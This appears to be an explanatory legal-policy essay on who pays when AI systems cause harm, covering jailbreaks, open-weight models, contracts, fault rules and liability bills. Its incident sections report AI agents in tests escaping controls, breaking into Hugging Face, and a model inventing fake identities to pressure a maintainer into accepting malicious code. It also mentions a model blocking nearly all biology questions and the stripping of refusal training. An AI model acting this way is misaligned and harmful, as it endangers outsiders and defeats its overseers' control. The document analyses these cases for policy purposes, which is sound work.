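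A jailbreak can also harm the deployer. In December 2023, according to Haykel, users manipulated a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot into agreeing to sell a car worth about $70,000 for $1. Unlike Moffatt, these users knew that the offer wasn't genuine, so it would be unfair to make the dealer honour it. But the dealer had barely customised the chatbot for selling cars, so it would have had a weak claim against the developer for the embarrassment.

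Some users get past a safeguard and hurt themselves. Under California's basic negligence rule, as restated in a California Legislature analysis, people are responsible for injuries they carelessly cause, except to the extent that the injured person brought the injury on themselves. It seems fair to reduce the damages owed to an adult who bypasses a filter for fun. The case for a reduction is much weaker if the user is a child or in crisis, because the safeguard exists to protect people who may not be able to protect themselves.

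### An open-weight model that someone else has altered

After releasing an open-weight model, a developer can't repair or withdraw other people's copies, so whoever alters the model or builds a product on it is usually better able to prevent harm. Anat Lior, a law professor, told Axios that leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share if their choices contributed to the harm.

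Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, the original developer would remain responsible as the manufacturer unless it proved that someone else had changed the model's abilities, behaviour or risks in a way it could not reasonably have foreseen, and that this change had caused the harm. Ordinary customisation wouldn't count, nor would any change that the developer should have known the release would make possible.

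Every developer knows that people can strip out refusal training, so the exception would almost never cover a model altered this way. The claimant would still have to show that the model was defective and that the defect caused the harm, so the developer would not be liable for every crime committed with a stripped copy. But the bill would make releasing a powerful open model much riskier for the developer. That may be right for a model that gives novices serious help with weapons. For a weaker model, the bill could discourage a useful release while preventing little harm, since criminals could get similar help elsewhere.

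Calabresi's test suggests judging whether it was reasonable to release the weights, given what the developer's tests showed the model could do with its safeguards removed. The person who altered the model should be responsible for what they added. If a company retrains an open model to give medical advice and the model recommends the wrong doses, the original developer could hardly have prevented the error.

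### When a deployer becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act has its own rule for passing regulatory duties along the chain. Under Article 25, a deployer or other company becomes the provider of a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants, if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
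- changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

A company that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for rejecting job applicants would meet the last condition. It would take over the provider's duties, and the original provider would have to give it the necessary information and technical help, unless that provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. These rules were not yet in force when Axios described them in August 2026.

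For general-purpose models, another test applies. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies such a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵. The threshold spares small businesses from duties they couldn't meet, but computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is. Removing refusal training, for example, takes a tiny fraction of the threshold.

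### How contracts move the cost

Companies also divide the cost among themselves by contract. In a disclaimer, a company declines responsibility for certain losses. Many software contracts also cap the vendor's liability, often at a year's fees. In an indemnity, a company promises to cover someone else's losses from a claim. A usage policy lets the developer argue later that a customer or user broke its rules.

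Suppose a deployer pays a developer $200,000 a year under a contract with such a cap. A flaw in the model injures someone, and the deployer pays $10 million in damages. The deployer can recover at most $200,000 from the developer, even if the developer was mostly at fault. If the contract also requires the deployer to indemnify the developer, and the victim sues the developer instead, the developer can recover what it pays from the deployer.

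The victim never signed this contract, so it generally can't stop them from suing either company. The contract can shift the final loss from one company to the other, but only if the other can pay, so an indemnity from a bankrupt deployer is worth very little.

These clauses can be useful. A large bank that asks a developer to switch off a safeguard should probably have to cover the resulting claims, because the bank controls the risk. But a start-up that clicks "accept" on standard terms has no real chance to negotiate and may not know what it is accepting. A usage policy is also a weak precaution unless the developer enforces it, since writing a ban takes almost no effort.

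The Future of Life Institute's bill would void any clause that makes a deployer indemnify a developer for liability under the bill. That would protect the start-up, but it would also let the bank escape its promise. A better rule would enforce indemnities only for risks that the deployer controls or that the developer has clearly disclosed. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive addresses a different problem. It prevents companies from using contracts to limit what they owe the injured person.

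### Who pays when some wrongdoers can't?

When several parties contribute to a harm, many courts assign each a percentage of the fault, an approach called comparative fault. Suppose a jury sets damages at $10 million and assigns 50% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the deployer and 20% to the user. Suppose also that the deployer is bankrupt and the user has no money.

If each party owes only its own share, the victim collects $5 million from the developer and nothing from the deployer or the user. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full damages from any one wrongdoer, so the developer pays $10 million. The developer can then seek contribution, meaning repayment of the others' shares, but here it cannot collect the deployer's $3 million or the user's $2 million.

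American states have different rules, and some combine the two. In California negligence cases, joint and several liability generally covers economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but not pain and suffering. The table assumes that $6 million of the damages are economic.

| Rule | Victim collects from the developer | Victim's uncompensated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its share | $5 million | $5 million |
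| Joint and several liability | $10 million | None |
| California's mixed rule | $8 million | $2 million |

Texas generally applies joint and several liability only to a defendant with more than 50% of the fault. The developer in the example would pay $5 million there, but it would owe the full $10 million if the jury had put its share at 51%.

The main argument for joint and several liability is that the victim has done nothing wrong, so a wrongdoer should bear the risk that the others can't pay. It also gives developers a reason to check who is building on their models and to require deployers to carry insurance. The main objection is that a developer with 5% of the fault could have to pay for everyone else's carelessness. Developers might then refuse to serve start-ups. Joint and several liability seems justified when the developer's share of the fault is substantial, but harder to defend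 when it is very small. A rule that increased the developer's liability gradually with its share would be better than Texas's sudden jump.

Jailbreaks create another difficulty, because a jury may reasonably assign 90% of the fault to a criminal who used one to cause harm deliberately. If each party owes only its share, a careless developer pays just 10%, even though its safeguard was meant to stop such criminals. Under the Restatement, someone who negligently fails to protect others from a particular intentional wrong is also liable for the intentional wrongdoer's share. Not every state follows that rule, but it fits failed safeguards well.

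### Agents that act outside their instructions

When an agent does something nobody asked for, every company involved may be tempted to blame the agent. If that succeeded, the victim would get nothing, because the agent has no money to pay damages. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, September 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

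California has settled part of this question with AB 316, which added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code and has been in force since 1 January 2026. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability. They can also present evidence that others were at fault, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

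If the gym incident had happened in California, AB 316 would have barred Anthropic, OpenClaw's makers and Andrew from arguing that the assistant acted on its own. Each could still have blamed the others. The law doesn't make anyone liable by itself, and Baker Botts, a law firm, describes the ban as narrow. A company can still argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen what the agent did. That argument differs from the banned one, though the two may sound alike, because foreseeability depends on what the company knew and did, so a court can examine its test results and earlier warnings.

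### Who could have prevented the Hugging Face attack?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had removed some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and some of the tasks were impossible. The agents looked online for the answers and broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find them. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists a series of warnings.

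| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders in charge of incident response still did not know how significant the messages were in early July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
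| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded an internal service, and investigators found signs of a takeover | It shut the service down, closed the known gaps and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents got out through a different flaw and broke into Hugging Face | It did not detect the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | The next day it asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
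| 19–20 July | Another alert led investigators to the agents | It linked them to the attack and stopped the test |

The least disruptive precaution was probably to keep the tests switched off after 5 July until OpenAI understood what the agents had been doing, which might have delayed research by days or weeks. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also had a review system for its products that it had not applied to these tests. The system flagged many of the dangerous actions when OpenAI later ran it on records of the incident.

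OpenAI should bear nearly all the responsibility, because it trained the models, designed the test and received the warnings, and no deployer or customer was involved. Other people's mistakes did help the agents. Some Hugging Face users had left login credentials in public, and both Hugging Face's systems and the outside software that OpenAI used had flaws. Those users could easily have protected their credentials, but they knew nothing about the test. Hugging Face detected and responded to the intrusion itself, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

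A public-interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in California on 29 September. The group alleges that the agents knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems and that OpenAI staff caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI's early warnings are good evidence that it should have foreseen an escape, but weaker evidence that anyone there knew the agents were breaking into Hugging Face, since OpenAI says it found signs of their involvement only on 20 July, a week after the break-in. The group wants a court order against unauthorised access. California's attorney general, who sued in November, also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered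 changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

### Who could have prevented the attack in the UK test?

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge, in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

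The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test live, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible within its intended limits. The institute says it did not anticipate behaviour this severe, while the software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" in that setup (Willison's weblog). The institute could have prevented the attack with fairly little effort by limiting which sites the agents could reach. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) accepts that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

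Anthropic's training also made a difference. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, compared with one of 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is imperfect, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the test in simulations. Mythos 5 often attacked even when, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

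The institute should bear most of the responsibility for this incident because it is an expert tester that chose to remove the safeguards and knew the model's behaviour was uncertain. An ordinary business that gave the same model internet access would have a much stronger case against Anthropic, because it could reasonably expect the model not to invent identities and deceive strangers.

Testers can also cause harm through a simple mistake. Anthropic has disclosed four other incidents in tests that an outside contractor built. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. The contractor could have prevented this most easily by checking the connection before each test. Anthropic could also have checked, and it had more to lose, so relying entirely on the contractor was a poor way to save money.

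## Should developers be strictly liable, liable only for fault, or protected if they test well?

Whether a company should pay for a harm even if it was careful is a separate question from which company could most easily have prevented it. Suppose a developer red-teams its model's safeguards for thousands of hours, but a criminal jailbreaks the model and uses it to shut down a regional power grid, and hundreds of people die. Under strict liability, the developer pays anyway. Under a fault rule such as negligence, it probably doesn't, because it took reasonable care. Under a safe harbour, which protects a company that meets stated conditions, it might escape liability even if its testing had been poor, provided it had published a safety plan or passed an audit. American legislators have considered bills of all three kinds.

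### The case for strict liability

Someone who blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the neighbour's broken windows, however careful they were. The law treats blasting as "abnormally dangerous", meaning it is uncommon and can cause serious harm even when people do it carefully. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that the law should treat developing the most advanced AI in much the same way.

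In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) mainly objects to negligence because courts ask too narrow a question. When an SUV driver runs over a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding. It doesn't ask whether the trip was worth the risk, or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to ask AI developers whether they used well-established safety techniques, but not whether they should have built the model at all. A strictly liable developer has to consider whether to build the model, because it will pay for the harm whatever precautions it took.

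Strict liability also doesn't require legislators to agree beforehand on how dangerous AI is. A developer that believes the danger is tiny should expect to pay very little. And it protects the people who need it most, bystanders such as those who lose their electricity because of someone else's chatbot. Unlike users, they can't put pressure on the developer by switching to a competitor.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) turns this idea into a model bill, separate from its product liability bill. The developer of a frontier model would be strictly liable if the model caused any of the following:

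- at least 100 deaths, or serious injury to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- at least $1 billion in property damage.

The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and powerful enough to cause harm on this scale. It exempts deployers, users, universities and ordinary software companies. Injured people could sue individually or as a class, and developers couldn't force them into private arbitration. Existing law would continue to apply to smaller harms.

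Harm counts towards these totals if it occurs in one event or over any 12 months. A chatbot that contributed to 100 separate suicides in a year could therefore meet the definition, even though most people wouldn't call that a catastrophe. The institute may intend this, but it would make the bill much broader than its title suggests. Proving the cause of each death would also be difficult.

Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, deals with a narrower problem. An agent told to start a profitable internet business might steal people's identities and hide what it has done. The user isn't at fault, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the agent's conduct would have been a tort had a human done it, and if neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the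 conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

Courts are unlikely to adopt strict liability for AI without new legislation. They have generally applied it to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. Weil argues that training frontier models takes so much computing power that it is clearly uncommon, but accepts that people will probably dispute whether it is risky enough to qualify. Ramakrishnan replies that dangerous abilities will seem less uncommon as more companies learn to build them.

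### The case for liability only for fault

Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence, starting from the benefits of AI that developers aren't paid for. Suppose a chatbot's answers about medicine doses save the public $10 million a year, cause $2 million of harm when people misuse them, and earn the developer $1 million. Under strict liability, the developer would pay more for the harm than it earned, so it would block the questions, and the public would lose a service worth far more than the harm. Under negligence, it would owe nothing as long as giving the answers was reasonable.

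Weil proposes subsidising useful AI instead of excusing the harm it does. But a general subsidy wouldn't change the developer's decision to block questions about doses. Even with $50 million from the government, the developer would still be $1 million better off blocking them. The subsidy would have to reward answers to those questions in particular, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature could design thousands of such payments.

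The history of vaccines suggests that this worry is realistic. In the 1980s, lawsuits helped drive several manufacturers out of the American market, and prices rose. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a no-fault fund that compensates people for certain vaccine injuries and is funded by a tax on each dose. Ramakrishnan cites research that credits this protection for manufacturers with reviving vaccine development. But few products have benefits as widely shared as a vaccine's, so the comparison fits a medical chatbot better than an agent that writes exploits.

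Ramakrishnan also disputes Weil's account of negligence. Courts can find a company negligent for offering a product at all. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. Developers have argued instead that they took reasonable precautions. But drug companies had regulators and clinical trials to show which drugs were too dangerous, and a jury would have much less evidence about a new model.

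The argument about lost benefits is convincing for everyday harms but much weaker against the Future of Life Institute's bill, because answers about medicine rarely contribute to 100 deaths. A developer worried about that bill would mainly restrict help with pathogens and attacks on infrastructure. Some researchers would lose useful tools, but most users would notice little difference.

### The case for protecting developers that test well

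A safe harbour gives developers a reason to take precautions before anyone is hurt. Haykel calls it the "carrot" and says it is meant to encourage companies to be open about their practices, so that auditors and governments can find problems early. If an audit protected a developer in court, the developer would also have less reason to worry that its own test records could be used against it.

Illinois Senate Bill 3444 offered developers very generous protection from liability for "critical harms", which included death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). A developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report would be liable for these harms only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A developer could also qualify for this protection by agreeing to follow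 the EU's safety requirements or by reaching a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or at a computing cost above $100 million.

The Future of Life Institute wants strict liability for almost the same set of disasters. The Illinois bill could also have made a careless developer immune if its model injured 100 people, while leaving it open to ordinary negligence claims if the model injured 99.

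According to Cutinello, a reporter at The Daily Line, the bill was OpenAI's initiative. The company said its approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor, told Munis that proving a developer had caused harm intentionally would be very hard. Weil called the bill "pretty indefensible". Anthropic backed another bill, SB 3261, which would have required safety plans and made developers liable for serious harm to children.

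OpenAI then changed its position. In May 2026 it told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the bill's liability safe harbour, according to Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026). On 22 May the bill went back to the committee that assigns bills (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026), and it has not become law.

In July the state's governor, JB Pritzker, instead signed SB 315, which requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). The law also requires annual independent audits, which California and New York don't, and OpenAI endorsed it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. It doesn't offer developers immunity in return for the audits.

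California's SB 813 was a better proposal than SB 3444. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025 with backing from the non-profit Fathom. The Attorney General would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model hurt someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, but the injured person could have rebutted this with evidence. The bill stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee that year.

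A presumption is much easier to defend than immunity because a victim can still win by showing that the developer misled the auditor or ignored a warning. But it would be reliable only if the certificate were, and certifiers would have a reason to be lenient because developers would prefer lenient certifiers and the certifiers would need their fees. The Attorney General would have been able to withdraw a certifier's approval, but might not have discovered the leniency until after an accident.

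Other legislators want to make it easier to sue developers. The federal AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would allow lawsuits under rules based on product liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3590* (2026) sets out similar rules for the state. Neither would make developers pay for all harm regardless of defect or fault, so both are closer to present law than the Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill is.

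| Bill | What it would do | Supporters and opponents | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island SB 358 | Make developers liable for some wrongful acts by agents when nobody else is at fault | Weil helped design it | Introduced in 2025 |
| California SB 813 | Presume reasonable care if an approved private body has certified the model | Fathom backed it | Stalled in committee in 2025 |
| Federal AI LEAD Act | Let people sue developers over defective AI systems | Durbin and Hawley introduced it | Congress has not passed it |
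| Illinois SB 3444 | Protect developers from liability for critical harms unless they were reckless or acted intentionally | OpenAI backed the bill but later rejected the safe harbour; Anthropic opposed the bill | Returned to committee in May 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3261 | Require safety plans and create liability for serious harm to children | Anthropic backed it | Went to a subcommittee in February 2026 |
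| Illinois SB 315 | Require published frameworks and annual independent audits | OpenAI endorsed it | Became law in July 2026 |

### Can courts judge safeguards?

Under strict liability, a court doesn't have to decide whether a safeguard was good enough, which is an advantage given how much experts disagreed about the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. The Future of Life Institute argues that proving negligence is an "impossible burden" for victims when a few companies hold the evidence.

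Ramakrishnan thinks courts can judge whether an AI developer was at fault without knowing what every parameter does, just as they can judge a driver without understanding the driver's brain. In cases about cars, courts look at the manufacturer's policies, its decisions and the accident rates of its models, and they can do the same for AI. Finding expert witnesses may be harder. Many independent experts used to work for the leading developers, and some probably still own shares in them. Outside testers also depend on the developers for access to models, so they could lose their work if they testified against one.

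Strict liability wouldn't make carelessness irrelevant in court either. The victim would still have to show that the model caused the harm, and courts are more lenient about causation when the defendant was clearly at fault. In one American case, a sailor fell off a ship, and over five hours passed between the last sighting of him and the discovery that he was gone. The captain decided not to look for him. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved the sailor, but the court ordered full damages. Victims of a cyberattack might need the same leniency if they can't prove which model the attacker used, so they would have good reason to look for evidence of carelessness.

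### Better testing, or less of it?

Supporters of liability expect it to make developers compete on safety. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* accepts that this argument has some merit. Evidence from other industries is mixed. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that lawyers investigating private claims helped bring about car recalls. Other studies found that bad publicity from lawsuits deterred companies more than the damages did. This somewhat favours a negligence standard, because claimants have more reason to expose a company's mistakes when they must prove fault.

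For makers of toxic chemicals, by contrast, liability can discourage safety research. A company that studies whether its product causes cancer may produce the evidence victims need to prove their case, so it can be safer for the company not to look. Strict liability wouldn't solve this, since a study showing that the product caused the harm would be just as damaging. Proof that the company knew of the danger could also bring punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish and deter serious wrongdoing.

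As a partial remedy, the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would require developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If records were missing, a court could assume that they would have counted against the developer. When judging whether a model was defective, the court would consider whether the red-teamers had enough independence, time and access, and whether the safeguards were "reasonably robust" against jailbreaks. These rules would discourage developers from destroying evidence, but would do less about studies that developers never thought of doing.

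Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages when a developer causes harm and either fails to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose it or doesn't hire competent outside investigators. This seems a better way to encourage testing than SB 3444's immunity, because the developer would gain from looking for problems and would still have to pay for harm from those it carelessly left unfixed.

Little direct evidence shows whether liability makes AI developers block too much. The protections for teenagers that Character.AI and OpenAI introduced after families sued seem more overdue than excessive, and publicity may have prompted them as much as the lawsuits did. Fable 5 initially blocked almost all biology questions without any comparable lawsuit, so developers can block too much for other reasons.

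### Small developers and open-weight models

The Future of Life Institute's bill sets a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, which exempts most small companies because few can afford that much computing power. The threshold will become a poorer measure of danger as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing power. The bill would then not cover some dangerous models, although negligence law would still apply to them.

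Small deployers could suffer even if a law exempts them. In the late 1980s, patients sued over defective jaw implants. The small company that made them went bankrupt, so many patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a cheap material used in the implants. DuPont mostly won, but it and other large suppliers became reluctant to sell materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo, in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, found that innovation in implants then fell sharply. AI developers could likewise stop serving start-ups in risky fields such as mental health if they had to pay for the start-ups' mistakes.

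The Future of Life Institute would make developers of open-weight models strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, including those caused by altered versions. Like the institute's product liability bill, this would discourage some useful releases, leaving outside researchers and defenders with fewer models they can study and run themselves. A fault rule lets a court weigh that loss against how much a particular model helps attackers.

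Ramakrishnan also points out that a developer could reduce its legal risk by choosing a more dangerous form of release, open weights. When a developer keeps a model on its own servers, its logs may contain evidence that an attacker used the model. An open-weight model leaves no such logs, so victims may never be able to prove which model was responsible. Under negligence, a jury could at least hold the choice of release against the developer, if the case reached a jury.

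### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose a $50 million safeguard would reduce the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The expected saving to society is $100 million, twice what the safeguard costs. But a developer worth $20 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected saving is only $20 million. Under strict liability, the developer therefore has no financial reason to buy the safeguard.

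A negligence rule can give the developer a stronger reason to buy the safeguard, because doing so may free it from liability altogether. Suppose the safeguard lowers the chance of the disaster from 0.5% to 0.4%, and a court would consider the developer careful only if it had the safeguard.

| Rule | Expected cost without the safeguard | Expected cost with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $100 million in damages | $130 million: $50 million for the safeguard and $80 million in damages |
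| Negligence | $100 million in damages | $50 million for the safeguard |

The developer saves $50 million by buying the safeguard under negligence but loses $30 million under strict liability. This is a strong argument for negligence in exactly the cases that the Future of Life Institute's bill covers. But it depends on courts judging accurately. A developer that thought it had more than about a 63% chance of losing in court even with the safeguard would save money by not buying it. And if the chance of disaster without the safeguard were only 0.2%, the expected damages would be $40 million, so the developer wouldn't buy the safeguard under either rule.

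A developer that has already caused a disaster may have even less reason to be careful. If it faces a ruinous judgment in two years, it might rush out a risky new model in the hope of earning enough to survive, because it expects to collapse otherwise.

Very large developers have more to lose. Florida puts OpenAI's value at more than $850 billion, so in theory OpenAI could pay for the whole $100 billion disaster and would gain from buying the safeguard. But that value is based mostly on expected future profits, and it would probably fall steeply after the disaster, when victims needed the money.

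Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how quickly a valuable company's ability to pay compensation can come into doubt. The company, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, October 2026). In early December, a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, December 2026).

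That is about five times what a Los Angeles jury awarded one woman in the social media case against Meta and YouTube. Character.AI may have other assets or insurance, but people with injury claims usually share what is left after secured lenders and bankruptcy costs are paid. A buyer in this kind of sale can generally take over the business free of earlier claims, so the chatbots may keep running while the people they allegedly harmed go partly unpaid. Families may recover more by suing Google, if they can show it shares the blame.

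Asbestos produced the same problem on a much larger scale. Johns-Manville, a leading manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the claims against it. For many years, the trust that took over those claims has paid only about 5% of their assessed value.

### Compulsory insurance

A law could require developers to carry insurance, as drivers must. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has reason to demand safeguards or charge more without them. In the example, the developer would need about $30 billion of insurance on top of its own $20 billion before the safeguard saved it as much in premiums and damages as the $50 million it cost.

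No insurer sells that much cover for AI. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one source thought the figure was much lower. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and several large insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims more broadly.

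Insurers fear that one flaw in a popular model could cause thousands of claims on the same day. They can spread the cost of unrelated car crashes across many customers, but not the cost of a failure that affects every customer at once. The exclusions also make the judgment-proof problem worse among deployers, because a small deployer that loses its insurance may be unable to pay for even one serious injury.

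Insurance helps prevent harm only if insurers can tell good safeguards from bad ones. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff draw lessons from cybersecurity and doubt that liability and insurance can be the main way to regulate AI safety. A modest insurance requirement would still help compensate someone like the hospital patient in the earlier example for a single injury, but it would do much less to prevent a disaster on the scale of the power grid attack.

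### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil (2024) argues that courts should be able to award punitive damages more freely, so that developers pay for a catastrophe before it happens. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil discusses letting people sue over "nearly catastrophic" disasters.

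In the example, the developer could pay for only $20 billion of a $100 billion disaster, so it ignores the other $80 billion. The safeguard reduces that unpaid loss by $80 million in expectation. Suppose the same weakness also has a 10% chance of first causing a smaller incident, which the safeguard would prevent. If the court added $800 million in punitive damages for that incident, the developer would expect to save another $80 million by buying the safeguard. Its total expected saving would be $100 million, the same as society's, and it could afford the award.

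Punitive damages might work for an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, which did limited damage but exposed a serious weakness. The method fails if such incidents seldom precede disasters. If the chance of a smaller incident were only 0.2%, the punitive damages would have to be $40 billion, twice what the developer is worth.

Courts would also have to estimate the harm from a catastrophe that never happened. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. If the smaller incident caused $10 million of harm, an award of $800 million would be 80 times that. The court has sometimes taken potential harm into account, but a developer would appeal. Near-miss damages are a good idea when the link to a larger danger is clear, but such cases may be rare.

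### What nuclear power suggests

American law on nuclear accidents combines private insurance, a shared fund and a cap on liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to roughly $160 million for each reactor it runs. Together these layers provide about $16 billion, which is also the limit on liability, and Congress decides whether to provide more. Insurers paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but no major disaster has yet tested the shared fund.

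A similar scheme would give people harmed by AI a more reliable source of compensation. Each developer would also have a reason to care about the others' safety, because it would have to help pay for their accidents. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants. But there are dozens of reactors and only a handful of leading AI developers. If five developers had to provide $100 billion, each would owe $20 billion, which is everything the developer in the example has.

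A cap also gives developers less reason to take care. If the law limited that developer's liability to $10 billion, the safeguard would save it only $10 million. This is tolerable for nuclear power because a federal regulator licenses and inspects reactors. No American agency does this for AI models, so a cap would weaken the incentive without inspections to make up for it. A public fund that compensates victims and then recovers what it can from a careless developer would be safer than a cap alone.

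### Regulation in place of litigation

Ramakrishnan wrote in 2024 that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared and detailed rules might be premature. By 2026 Ramakrishnan had concluded that those abilities were emerging and that liability could no longer be the main defence. On this later view, developers should have to investigate and reduce serious risks before anyone is hurt, and independent experts should have the legal power to check that they do.

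Weil still prefers liability. Regulation requires political agreement about how serious the danger is, and regulators know less than developers about how to reduce it. A company that only has to follow a rule also has little reason to do more than the rule requires. These are good reasons to keep liability alongside regulation, especially for ordinary injuries that a developer can afford to compensate.

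These arguments are less persuasive for catastrophes. A regulator can order a developer to install the $50 million safeguard, or forbid a release without it, even if the company is worth very little. But the regulator has to know that the safeguard exists and roughly how much it reduces the risk. Companies still hold most of that knowledge, so a regulator would need access to their models, their test records and the staff who can explain them.
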